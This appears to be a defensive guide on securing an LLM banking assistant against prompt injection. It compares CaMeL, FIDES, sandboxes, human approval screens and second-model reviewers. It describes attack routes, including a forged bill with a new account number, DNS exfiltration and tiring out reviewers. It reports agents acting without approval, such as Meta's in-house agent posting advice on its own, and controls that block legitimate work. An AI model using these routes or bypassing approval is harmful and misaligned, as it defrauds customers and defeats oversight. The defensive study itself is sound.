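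The bank already uses an action selector when the model chooses which form to show. It could use context minimisation for refunds. After the model has chosen a fee, the software would remove Priya's message, and the model would write its reply from the gate's result alone. A customer who typed "confirm that you owe me £500" could not then get that sentence into the bank's reply.

Restricted answers help only if they are very restricted. A choice between eight labels carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which is too little to hold an instruction. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting untrusted documentation into a strict format, with method names of at most 30 characters, for example. A 30-character name made of lower-case letters and underscores can carry

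30 × log₂ 27 ≈ 143 bits

In a blog post, Willison (2025) doubts that this is safe, because an attacker could invent a method name that reads like a command.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not the data that passes between them. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, adds a check on that data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the earlier system as a planning model, a quarantined model and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan.

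Suppose a mortgage adviser asks the bank's staff assistant to send the valuation report to the solicitor named in the latest email about the Nair mortgage.

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to find the email, extract the solicitor's address, fetch the report and send it.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
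3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The planning model sees neither the email nor the address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers. The address has an outside email as its source. The report comes from the bank's files, and its permitted readers are the Nairs, their solicitor and the mortgage team.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter applies the policy for the email tool, which requires every recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment.

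A thief might send an email saying that the solicitor has a new address. The quarantined model could then return the thief's address, and a dual-model design without tags would send the report there. CaMeL's interpreter would block the outgoing email, because the thief is not a permitted reader of the report. The check works only if the bank has the solicitor's real address on file.

Narisetty and colleagues cite results from CaMeL's own paper, in which CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

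### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program before it sees any results, but some tasks require an agent to look at a result before choosing the next step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft address this in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their system, FIDES, lets the agent choose one step at a time. It labels all the agent's data and checks those labels before each tool call.

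A label records whether data is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the stricter label:

- Readers(result) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y)
- The result is trusted only if both x and y are trusted.

For example, only Priya may read a summary that combines her joint account statement with her private savings statement.

A model's output takes on the labels of everything in its context, because no one can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced the output. Software then allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it is based on trusted data, and lets information leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

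With labels alone, a single untrusted email in the context would block every later payment. To avoid this, FIDES stores any tool result that would make the context less trusted or more confidential, and shows the model only a variable name. The model can pass that variable to another tool, so it can forward an email without reading it.

Sometimes the agent's task depends on a fact about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An isolated model can read the email and return only yes or no. An attacker could make the answer wrong, but one bit cannot carry an instruction. A policy may therefore let the agent use the answer to decide whether to create a calendar entry.

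Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, without this restriction to yes-or-no answers. When the policies were on, none of the attacks did what the policies were meant to prevent. When the policies were off, they counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The hidden variables therefore helped a lot on their own, but only the policies stopped the remaining attacks. The next table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed without an attack.

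| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding policies to an ordinary agent lowered the average across the four groups from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50%. It did badly on travel tasks because GPT-4o often misused the variables, and a stronger model, o1, raised its score there from 41% to 68%. Many of the banking failures were deliberate refusals, because the task was to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

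The security result depends on accurate labels, which were unusually easy to assign in the test. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The bank has no list of future attacks, so its labels would depend on how accurately its inventory records who could have written each field.

### Sandboxes and network limits

Policies work best when each tool does one well-defined thing, but a tool that runs code can do almost anything. For example, the bank might let the assistant write Python to total a customer's spending by category. A gate that checks only the tool's name cannot distinguish a program that adds up payments from one that copies them to a stranger.

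*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and CaMeL-style controls to agents that use a computer's command line. It tested each control on five models, using 200 attack-task combinations per model. Neither control clearly reduced attack success. Progent also reduced the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models with task-completion data. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations, which may have performed worse because one command-line tool covers so many different actions.

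A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files and limits on memory and running time. It limits what code can do without anyone having to understand the code. For the spending question, the bank's software would copy one customer's transactions into a new sandbox, run the program, take out the total and delete the sandbox. The sandbox would contain no passwords and no other customer's records. Malicious code could still produce a wrong total, but unless it exploited a flaw in the sandbox, it could not reach anything outside it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing every agent where possible, whichever design pattern it uses.

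The bank should also control where the code can send data. Code that adds up payments does not need a network connection, so its sandbox should have none. A tool that looks up a merchant needs one, but only to the merchant directory. The bank can send the tool's traffic through a proxy, a server that passes on requests only to permitted destinations.

These lists have several weaknesses:

- A permitted site may serve many customers. If the bank allows a file-sharing service, an attacker can receive data through their own account there.
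- A permitted site may redirect a request to another one, so the proxy has to check each new destination.
- Computers look up a site's name before they connect to it. Malicious code can put an account number into a name it looks up, and whoever runs that domain can read the number even if the proxy blocks the connection. The sandbox should therefore look up only permitted names.

The ChatGPT flaw that Check Point found was similar to the shared-site problem, because isolated environments could all leave notes in the same internal package service. A list of permitted destinations also doesn't restrict what those destinations send back. If an attacker can edit an entry in the merchant directory, the model may read an injection from a permitted source.

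### The cost in completed tasks

Independent tests suggest that these controls can reduce task completion by much more than CaMeL's drop from 84% to 77%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks on AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack tasks. For each target, a language model had six rounds to improve an injection, and its only feedback was how often each version succeeded. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, followed by the success rate of the adaptive attacks.

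| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

CaMeL gave the strongest protection overall, and none of the attacks on banking tasks succeeded against it. But it reduced each model's task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points. Progent reduced the rate by 4 to 11 points and still stopped most attacks.

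The benefit also depends on the model. Either control made a large difference for GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted 98.2% of the attacks, so CaMeL could stop only a few more, and it lowered the model's task completion rate by 30 percentage points. Based on this test alone, a team might reasonably leave CaMeL out. The reason to include it is that a stronger attacker might get past the model. This test used only six rounds of improvement, compared with hundreds of attempts in Google DeepMind's study.

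The defenders' main reply is that better models will lose fewer tasks to these defences. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which applies CaMeL to systems of several agents, expects this to happen with CaMeL as models get better at planning and writing code. FIDES's improvement with o1 supports this. Ma and colleagues' results are mixed. With CaMeL, GPT-5.4 mini completed 68% as many tasks as it did without a defence, compared with 39% for GPT-4o mini. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which completed the most tasks without a defence, completed only 43% as many with CaMeL.

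Better planning cannot help when the plan depends on something the agent has not yet read. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn* to test this. They found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, whereas all 60 of AgentDyn's do. For example, an agent buying something might reach a checkout page with an instruction to log in first. The agent has to follow this instruction to finish the task, even though it comes from an outside source.

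Across four models, undefended agents completed 10% to 60% of these tasks. Agents using Progent completed 3% to 25%, and those using CaMeL completed none. CaMeL's program had no steps for handling what the agent discovered during a task. When there were many tools, Progent often gave the agent the wrong permissions, and these errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool.

These results may overstate how much the defences reduce an agent's usefulness. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish their tasks without asking the user for confirmation, but agents in a real deployment could normally ask. CaMeL also needs extensive policies for each group of tasks, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests. A team that wrote such policies might score above zero. Li and colleagues also say that their attacks are weak against the newest models, which makes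 the benchmark a better test of usefulness than of security.

Training the model did better on these tasks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, completed 55% of them, and attacks succeeded 9% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that such training may be the more practical defence. *INFUSE* also found that, of the three defences it added, only the model-level one measurably improved security. So for open-ended work, deployers may have to choose between a control that blocks much of the work and a model that sometimes fails.

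A narrower control, ROPE, may offer a compromise. It checks where the sensitive arguments of a tool call came from and blocks values from untrusted text, but it does not hold the agent to a fixed plan. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o mini, ROPE reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 59.1% to 2.9%, while task completion fell from 46.7% to 43.3%. The result needs an independent check, because several researchers worked on both *AutoDojo* and ROPE.

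The bank's assistant mostly avoids this drawback because its tasks are predictable. A refund always involves the same steps, so staff can write the rules once and test them. A general assistant for employees would be much harder to restrict without making it useless.

### Harm that the controls allow

A gate cannot check whether a permitted action is a good idea. In one of the FIDES tests, the user asked an agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The descriptions of the transactions were hidden in variables, so the agent received only details such as amounts and dates. It flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The policies allowed the change because the agent had used only trusted data.

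These controls check only tool calls, so misleading text also gets through. If text in a payment reference makes the assistant give a customer a fraudster's phone number, there is no tool call to block. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this kind of harm from what the system aims to prevent.

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026), an independent researcher, uses separate defences for a model's actions and the text of its answers. Ordinary software uses the source of each input to decide which actions may go ahead, and Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text cannot authorise one. For the text of answers, the system has the model reduce untrusted text to plain facts, then labels those facts by source. This second defence comes without a guarantee, but with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model it raised the share of failed text attacks from 27% to 94%, or to 87% when the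 attacker adapted.

Labels can also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. Suppose an agent emails a landlord only if a tenant's balance is above £1,000. A landlord who receives the email learns something about the balance, even if the message is blank. FIDES does not track this kind of leak, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the omission as a deliberate relaxation. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything confidential could then use almost no tools whose effects outsiders can see.

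CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system. In one, an attacker causes an error that reveals something about a private value. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes a similar problem on the web, where an agent's legitimate actions on a site can reveal private information that the agent never sends. The bank's customer assistant is less exposed, because it shows a customer only her own data and doesn't browse the web. A staff assistant that reads confidential files and then visits outside websites is at greater risk.

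Wrong labels undermine this approach. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Pasted text is also a problem, because most of these systems trust it as if the user had typed it. Shkolnikov's design can give pasted text less authority than the user's own request, but the bank's website would then have to record which text the customer had pasted.

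The hardest tasks are those in which untrusted text has to determine the action. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. PIGuard, a filter that removes text resembling an injection, stopped all the standard attacks on GPT-4o mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. One successful attack looked like an ordinary bill. It listed a verification fee of 0.01 and a new account number for the payee, and the agent paid the attacker.

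That bill contained no obvious command for a filter to find, and the user had told the agent to take the payment details from it. A rule that blocks account numbers taken from untrusted text would stop the attack but also stop the agent from paying genuine bills. Narisetty and colleagues say that current systems handle such tasks by asking the user to approve the action.

A bank that offered bill payments could ask customers for fewer approvals by checking each bill against its own records. If the customer has paid the company before and the account number is the same, the gate could allow the payment up to a set limit. A new or changed account number would need the customer's approval.

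## Having people approve consequential actions

A policy gate can require human validation, which means holding an action until a person approves it. It might do this for a refund outside the bank's rules or a bill with a new account number. The person needs enough information to recognise a bad request and few enough requests to keep reading them, but many systems provide neither.

### Which actions need a person

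A person should approve or reject an action if the bank cannot easily undo it, it involves a lot of money, it affects someone who did not ask for it, or the fixed rules do not cover it.

| Action | Reason to ask a person | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Show a balance | None | Nobody |
| Refund a £12 fee within the policy | None | Nobody |
| Change a postal address | Hard to undo once a card is in the post | The customer |
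| Pay a bill to a new account number | Hard to undo once the money has gone | The customer |
| Refund a £180 fee | Outside the fixed rules | A trained employee |
| Remove a holder from a joint account | Affects someone else | Both account holders |
| Release a £400,000 mortgage payment | High value and hard to undo | Two employees |

The approver needs both the knowledge and the authority to decide. Only Priya Nair knows whether she has moved house, so an employee cannot usefully approve her change of address. She cannot approve an exception to the refund policy, because she would be giving herself the bank's money. All approvers must prove who they are through the bank's existing login and phone checks.

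Requiring approval from two employees is safer than requiring it from one only if they decide separately. Someone who sees that a colleague has approved a payment may assume that the colleague checked it, so the system should hide each decision until both employees have decided.

*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* describes two alternatives to asking first, both from research on automation. The system can act unless a person vetoes the action, or it can act and then inform them. The bank could change a customer's marketing preferences and then tell her, since she can change them back.

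*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) also distinguishes approval steps that software enforces from steps that rely only on an instruction to the agent. A single sentence in a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, can remove an instructed step. The bank's gate should therefore be software that holds the action until someone approves it, and cancels it if nobody answers in time.

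According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents on large platforms increasingly pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand control to a person, who can correct the details before the action goes ahead. A bank employee could use this to reduce a £180 refund to £90, and the gate would then check the new amount.

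### A bad and a good approval screen

Suppose Priya asks to change her address, and her phone shows this:

> Your assistant needs permission. I've checked your request and I'm ready to update your contact details. Is it OK to go ahead?
>
> Yes / No

She would probably press "Yes", and would be just as likely to if the new address belonged to a thief. A better screen shows what the bank is about to do.

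| What the screen shows | Where the bank gets it |
|---|---|
| Change your postal address | Pending request in the address system |
| From: 9 Canal Street, Leeds | Customer record |
| To: 22 Orchard Road, York | Pending request in the address system |
| Requested today at 14:02, using the website form on a Windows computer | Web server's log |
| Letters go to the new address from today, and new cards from 12 December | Address system's rules |
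| You can cancel this in the app until 12 December | Address system's rules |
| Buttons: "Change my address" and "I didn't ask for this" | Fixed text |

The address system should fill in all the text on this screen from the pending record, without using any text from the model. If an injection or a mistake has put the wrong address into a request, the same model may describe that request as correct. When Priya approves the request, the signed token ties her approval to the address she saw.

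Showing the source of a request helps a customer notice a theft, because she may recognise the new address but not the computer the request came from. For a bill, the screen should also show where the account number came from, such as an email that arrived this morning, and whether it differs from the number she paid last time. Pressing "I didn't ask for this" should end the session and alert the fraud team, because it gives the bank more information than "No" would.

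The bank should record the decision in its own log, along with the approver, the time and the values on the screen. A statement in the conversation that Priya agreed is not proof, because the model could have written it. The bank may also shorten or delete the conversation before she disputes the change.

Many existing products are closer to the bad screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent designs, found that most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line. A command can be accurate and still tell the user little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 user reports it analysed, 31 involved prompts that did not show what a command would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study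 of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action, as the bank's screen does.

### How much a better screen helps

Showing the approver the exact action is not always enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, and only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

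The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
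| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts around the action's effect, for example by stating just above the buttons that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, may have reduced harmful approvals further. But the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

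Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they rejected more harmless ones than people who saw only a short description. They had an advantage over real reviewers because half of the requests they saw were harmful, whereas a bank employee might go days without seeing a harmful one.

Priya's change of address is an easier case because the harm is visible in the address itself. The invoice problem is more relevant to an assistant that helps staff assemble files from confidential records, so that assistant's approval screen should list the records used in each attachment.

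### What repeated requests do to attention

The best data on routine approvals comes from coding agents, which may ask permission for dozens of commands in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates do not prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and show what the agent intends to do.

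An experiment in the same article gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a general coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee whose mistake would cost money. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it was testing. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have seen so many.

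Many users avoid approval requests altogether. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, another Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Anthropic describes this as accumulating trust. But the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. A bank should therefore be wary of software that uses past approvals to decide which requests to stop showing.

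The better remedy is to create fewer requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, because the agent could work freely inside fixed boundaries. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic now argues for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and running environment, instead of relying only on prompts and the model's own safeguards. The bank's narrow tools also reduce requests, since nobody has to approve a call to `get_balance`.

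### Trusting the agent too much

People may also miss a harmful action because they trust the agent. The tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied it with 303 people who worked with agents on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers had compromised the agents, and afterwards asked the participants whether they had noticed anything unusual.

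| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the output looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Three-quarters of the people who received an alert at the right moment still noticed nothing wrong. The alert helped more when the agent's work was easier to check. It raised the share who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, where checking a citation was quick, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task. Telling approvers to "check carefully" doesn't make checking any easier, so an approval screen should show the evidence needed for the decision, such as the old account number next to the new one.

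Technical experience did not protect people. IT professionals who saw only the opening notice did slightly worse than others, though the difference could be due to chance. Warnings could also backfire. Participants who missed the attack often said the reminders or alerts had increased their trust in the system.

Supervising an agent may still be better than working without one. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people working alone with people supervising an agent on websites designed to manipulate them. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental effort.

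*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies an old idea, the irony of automation, to long-term supervision: as machines take over a task, people get less practice at it but still have to step in when something unusual happens. A bank employee who only approves refunds may gradually forget how to investigate one. The bank can slow this by having reviewers handle some cases from start to finish.

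### The in-house agent at Meta

In March 2026, over-reliance on an agent's advice contributed to a security incident at Meta, separate from the Instagram account thefts. The Information first reported the incident, using internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval.

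The employee who had asked the question followed the advice. As a result, engineers could see company and user data they weren't authorised to see for about two hours, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It said that "no user data was mishandled", and a source told The Information that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the access. Meta's internal report also mentioned other contributing problems, which the news reports do not specify.

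An enforced approval step would have stopped the agent from posting on its own, but it might not have prevented the exposure, since the engineer could have found the advice plausible and approved it. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos of the AI safety company RAIDS AI points out that the agent needed only a person who trusted its output, not privileged access, to cause a breach.

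The more important decision was to make the change that exposed the data. A company can require a second person to approve any change that gives more people access to sensitive records, and show that person exactly who would gain access to what. The check should apply whether the idea came from a colleague, a manual or an agent. At the bank, denying the assistant a tool does not protect a system that employees have permission to change, because they can follow the assistant's advice and make the change themselves.

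### How many actions staff can review

Suppose the bank's assistants propose 2,000 actions a day, and an employee takes 30 seconds to review each one. That is close to the 33 seconds that people took with Hossain and colleagues' best screen. Reviewing everything would take

2,000 × 30 seconds = 60,000 seconds ≈ 16.7 hours

which is more than two full working days. If the gate sends only 5% of the actions to staff, they have 100 to review, and the work takes 50 minutes.

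If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who checks all 2,000 actions a day will see two harmful ones. A reviewer who approved every request without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time. Reviewers therefore get almost no feedback that they should slow down, and the bank cannot judge them by their accuracy.

Selective review changes the odds. Suppose the gate's rules pick out 80% of the harmful actions. The 100 actions that reach staff then include 1.6 harmful ones on average, or about one in 60. If the rules send staff a share s of all harmful actions, and staff stop a share d of those they see, the share that the review prevents is

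Prevented = s × d

When staff review everything, s is 100% but d may be very low. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a tired reviewer would stop 5% of harmful actions. A fresh reviewer who stops 17% of the harmful actions they see would do better overall if the rules sent them more than 5 ÷ 17, or about 29%, of all harmful actions. Trained bank staff may do much better than paid testers, but the comparison still favours selective review if fatigue affects them in a similar way. The bank might also divide the 100 actions between two people, since the testers' attention had fallen by the time they had seen 50.

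Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. Its reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. Because the fatigue is assumed, the result shows that extra review can reduce safety, but not how often it does so in practice. Under the same assumption, an attacker could tire a reviewer with many routine requests before sending a harmful one. Limiting the requests from each session would make this harder.

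Turan's simulation also illustrates how hard it is to decide which actions are risky. Three language models simulating reviewers agreed only moderately, rating between 45 and 87 of the 125 actions safe. The bank can avoid some of this disagreement by routing actions according to facts such as the amount, the age of the fee and whether the account number is new.

Fixed rules still miss harmful actions that look ordinary. An attacker who learns that staff review refunds above £50 can ask for £49. An action that is harmless by itself may also complete a harmful series, as with the auditor's attachment. If the rules pick out 80% of harmful actions, 0.4 a day would go ahead without review, or about 146 a year. The gate's limits on amounts and recipients keep the harm from each one small.

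The bank can also review a random sample of the actions that its rules let through. A 1% sample would be 19 actions a day and take less than ten minutes to review, but it would include a harmful action only about once every 250 days. The sample could reveal a common fault, such as an update that sends refunds to the wrong customers, but would rarely catch an isolated theft.

### Replacing some approvals with a second model

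Developers now use a second model to approve many of the actions they used to send to people, because a model does not get tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, ordinary rules allow low-risk actions such as reading a file, and a classifier model checks the rest. A quick check flags anything that might be dangerous, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions in a slower check. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%.

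Anthropic also gave the classifier the dangerous commands from its experiment with human testers. The classifier blocked 89% of them, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because people may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

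OpenAI offers a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, and argues that the approver should be separate because training the main agent to finish tasks encourages it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. According to *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI reports that its reviewing agent catches 90.3% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of prompt injections, with about 200 times fewer interruptions than manual approval. OpenAI stresses in its documentation that the feature changes only who reviews a request. It does not give the main agent access to more files or turn on its network connection.

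The main objection is that both models may fail on the same input. Suppose an attack gets past the bank's assistant 1% of the time and past the reviewing model 11% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, the attack gets past both

1% × 11% = 0.11%

of the time. If every text that deceives the assistant also deceives the reviewer, the figure is still 1%, and the second model has added nothing. The risk is probably greater when both models come from the same developer. Vaughan (2026) raises this concern about Codex, on the basis of data showing that AI reviewers comment less on code from their own product, which is only indirect evidence about security.

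Anthropic reduces the overlap by hiding some of the text from its classifier, which sees the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and an instruction on a web page does not reach the classifier directly. However, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a detail in a tool result or invented it. Anthropic accepts that an injection that hijacks the agent may still get past the classifier.

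The classifier also makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had done something its user had not agreed to, it missed about nine (17%). It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Human approvers' mistakes are not fully independent of the model's either. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16. Sending every command to both would have reduced misses from 116 to 110, so a tired person reviewing commands after the classifier adds little. A careful reviewer with few requests might add much more, and Anthropic still advises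 people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A second model is most useful to the bank as an extra check on the 1,900 actions that the rules would let through. It can send suspicious ones to staff. A false alarm takes 30 seconds of staff time, and a miss leaves the bank no worse off than it would be without the model. The model should not be able to release an action that the rules reserve for a person, because no model, however accurate, can determine whether Priya has moved to Orchard Road unless she confirms it.

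## Testing the controls together

The assistant's model, policy gate, permission checks and human approvers each fail sometimes. How well they protect customers together depends on how often they fail at the same time.

### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 13% chance of manipulating the model during a year, and that the gate then has a 5% chance of allowing a harmful tool call. The chance that both happen is

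13% × 5% = 0.65%

If the assistant can reach 100,000 records and a successful attacker takes them all, the expected loss is

0.65% × 100,000 = 650 records

If the assistant can reach only one record, the expected loss is 0.0065 records.

These figures are averages. Of 1,000 banks, six or seven would each lose 100,000 records with the wider access, or one record with the narrower access, and the rest would lose none. To get the same reduction from a better model, a bank would have to cut the 13% to 0.00013%.

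*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that multiplying miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. The calculation above avoids that assumption only if 5% is the gate's failure rate when an attacker already controls the model. A failure rate measured on the model's ordinary mistakes would probably be too low, because an attacker looks for calls that the gate handles badly.

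### One fault that disables several controls

Suppose a faulty update makes the bank's identity service label every customer as staff. The gate lets staff look up any account, so it allows the harmful call every time. The risk returns to 13%, the same as with no gate, even though the gate is applying its rules correctly.

If the database's row-level rules use the same label, the one-record limit disappears as well. The expected loss is then 13,000 records, two million times the 0.0065 the bank calculated.

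This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once. If the identity service has a probability c of being misconfigured when the attack comes, the risk is

Risk = 13% × (c + (1 − c) × 5%)

With c at 5%, the risk is 1.27%, almost twice the original figure. Halving the gate's own failure rate would reduce it to 0.96%, while eliminating the misconfiguration would bring it back to 0.65%.

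Layers that share an administrator's account can also fail from a common cause. If one account can edit the gate's rules, the database permissions and the logs, a thief who steals its password can change the rules and permissions to get access, then erase the evidence from the logs.

A shared data source has a similar effect. Suppose the gate and the approval screen both take a builder's account number from the same list of saved payees. A thief who changes that list gets past both, because the screen shows the customer the false number as the usual one. Narisetty and colleagues point out the same weakness in systems that label data by source, because every check relies on the same labels.

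The bank cannot give every control its own identity service, and several services would be harder to keep correct than one. It can reduce the risk from the shared service by having the gate refuse any session whose role and login method do not match. The database can also limit how many customers' records the assistant's account may read in an hour, whatever the identity service reports.

### How often model-based layers fail together

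Layers that rely on models can share weaknesses that are harder to see. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven jailbreak defences around one open-weight model. In all 15 pairs the researchers could measure, the two defences tended to fail on the same attacks. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. More attacks got past the whole set than multiplying the individual failure rates predicted.

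*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) suggests why layered jailbreak defences fail together. It found that 71% of the association between their failures came from how hard it was to get each kind of harmful answer from the undefended model. The researchers had expected the defences to fail together because they all protected the same model.

Suppose two filters each miss half of the most difficult fifth of attacks and catch everything else, so each misses 10% overall. Even if their misses within that fifth are unrelated, 5% of attacks get past both filters, compared with the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, well inside the measured range.

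A model from a second supplier may help less than a bank hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or if both were accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong. Those models are old, and the study measured errors on benchmark questions, not missed attacks. Still, the bank should measure how often both of its models miss the same attacks before it counts the second as a separate layer.

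None of the seven jailbreak defences was a set of handwritten rules, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model and a policy gate fail together. A gate that reads a fee's amount from the ledger is unaffected by the wording that deceived the model. But the people who write the gate may share assumptions with the people who test it.

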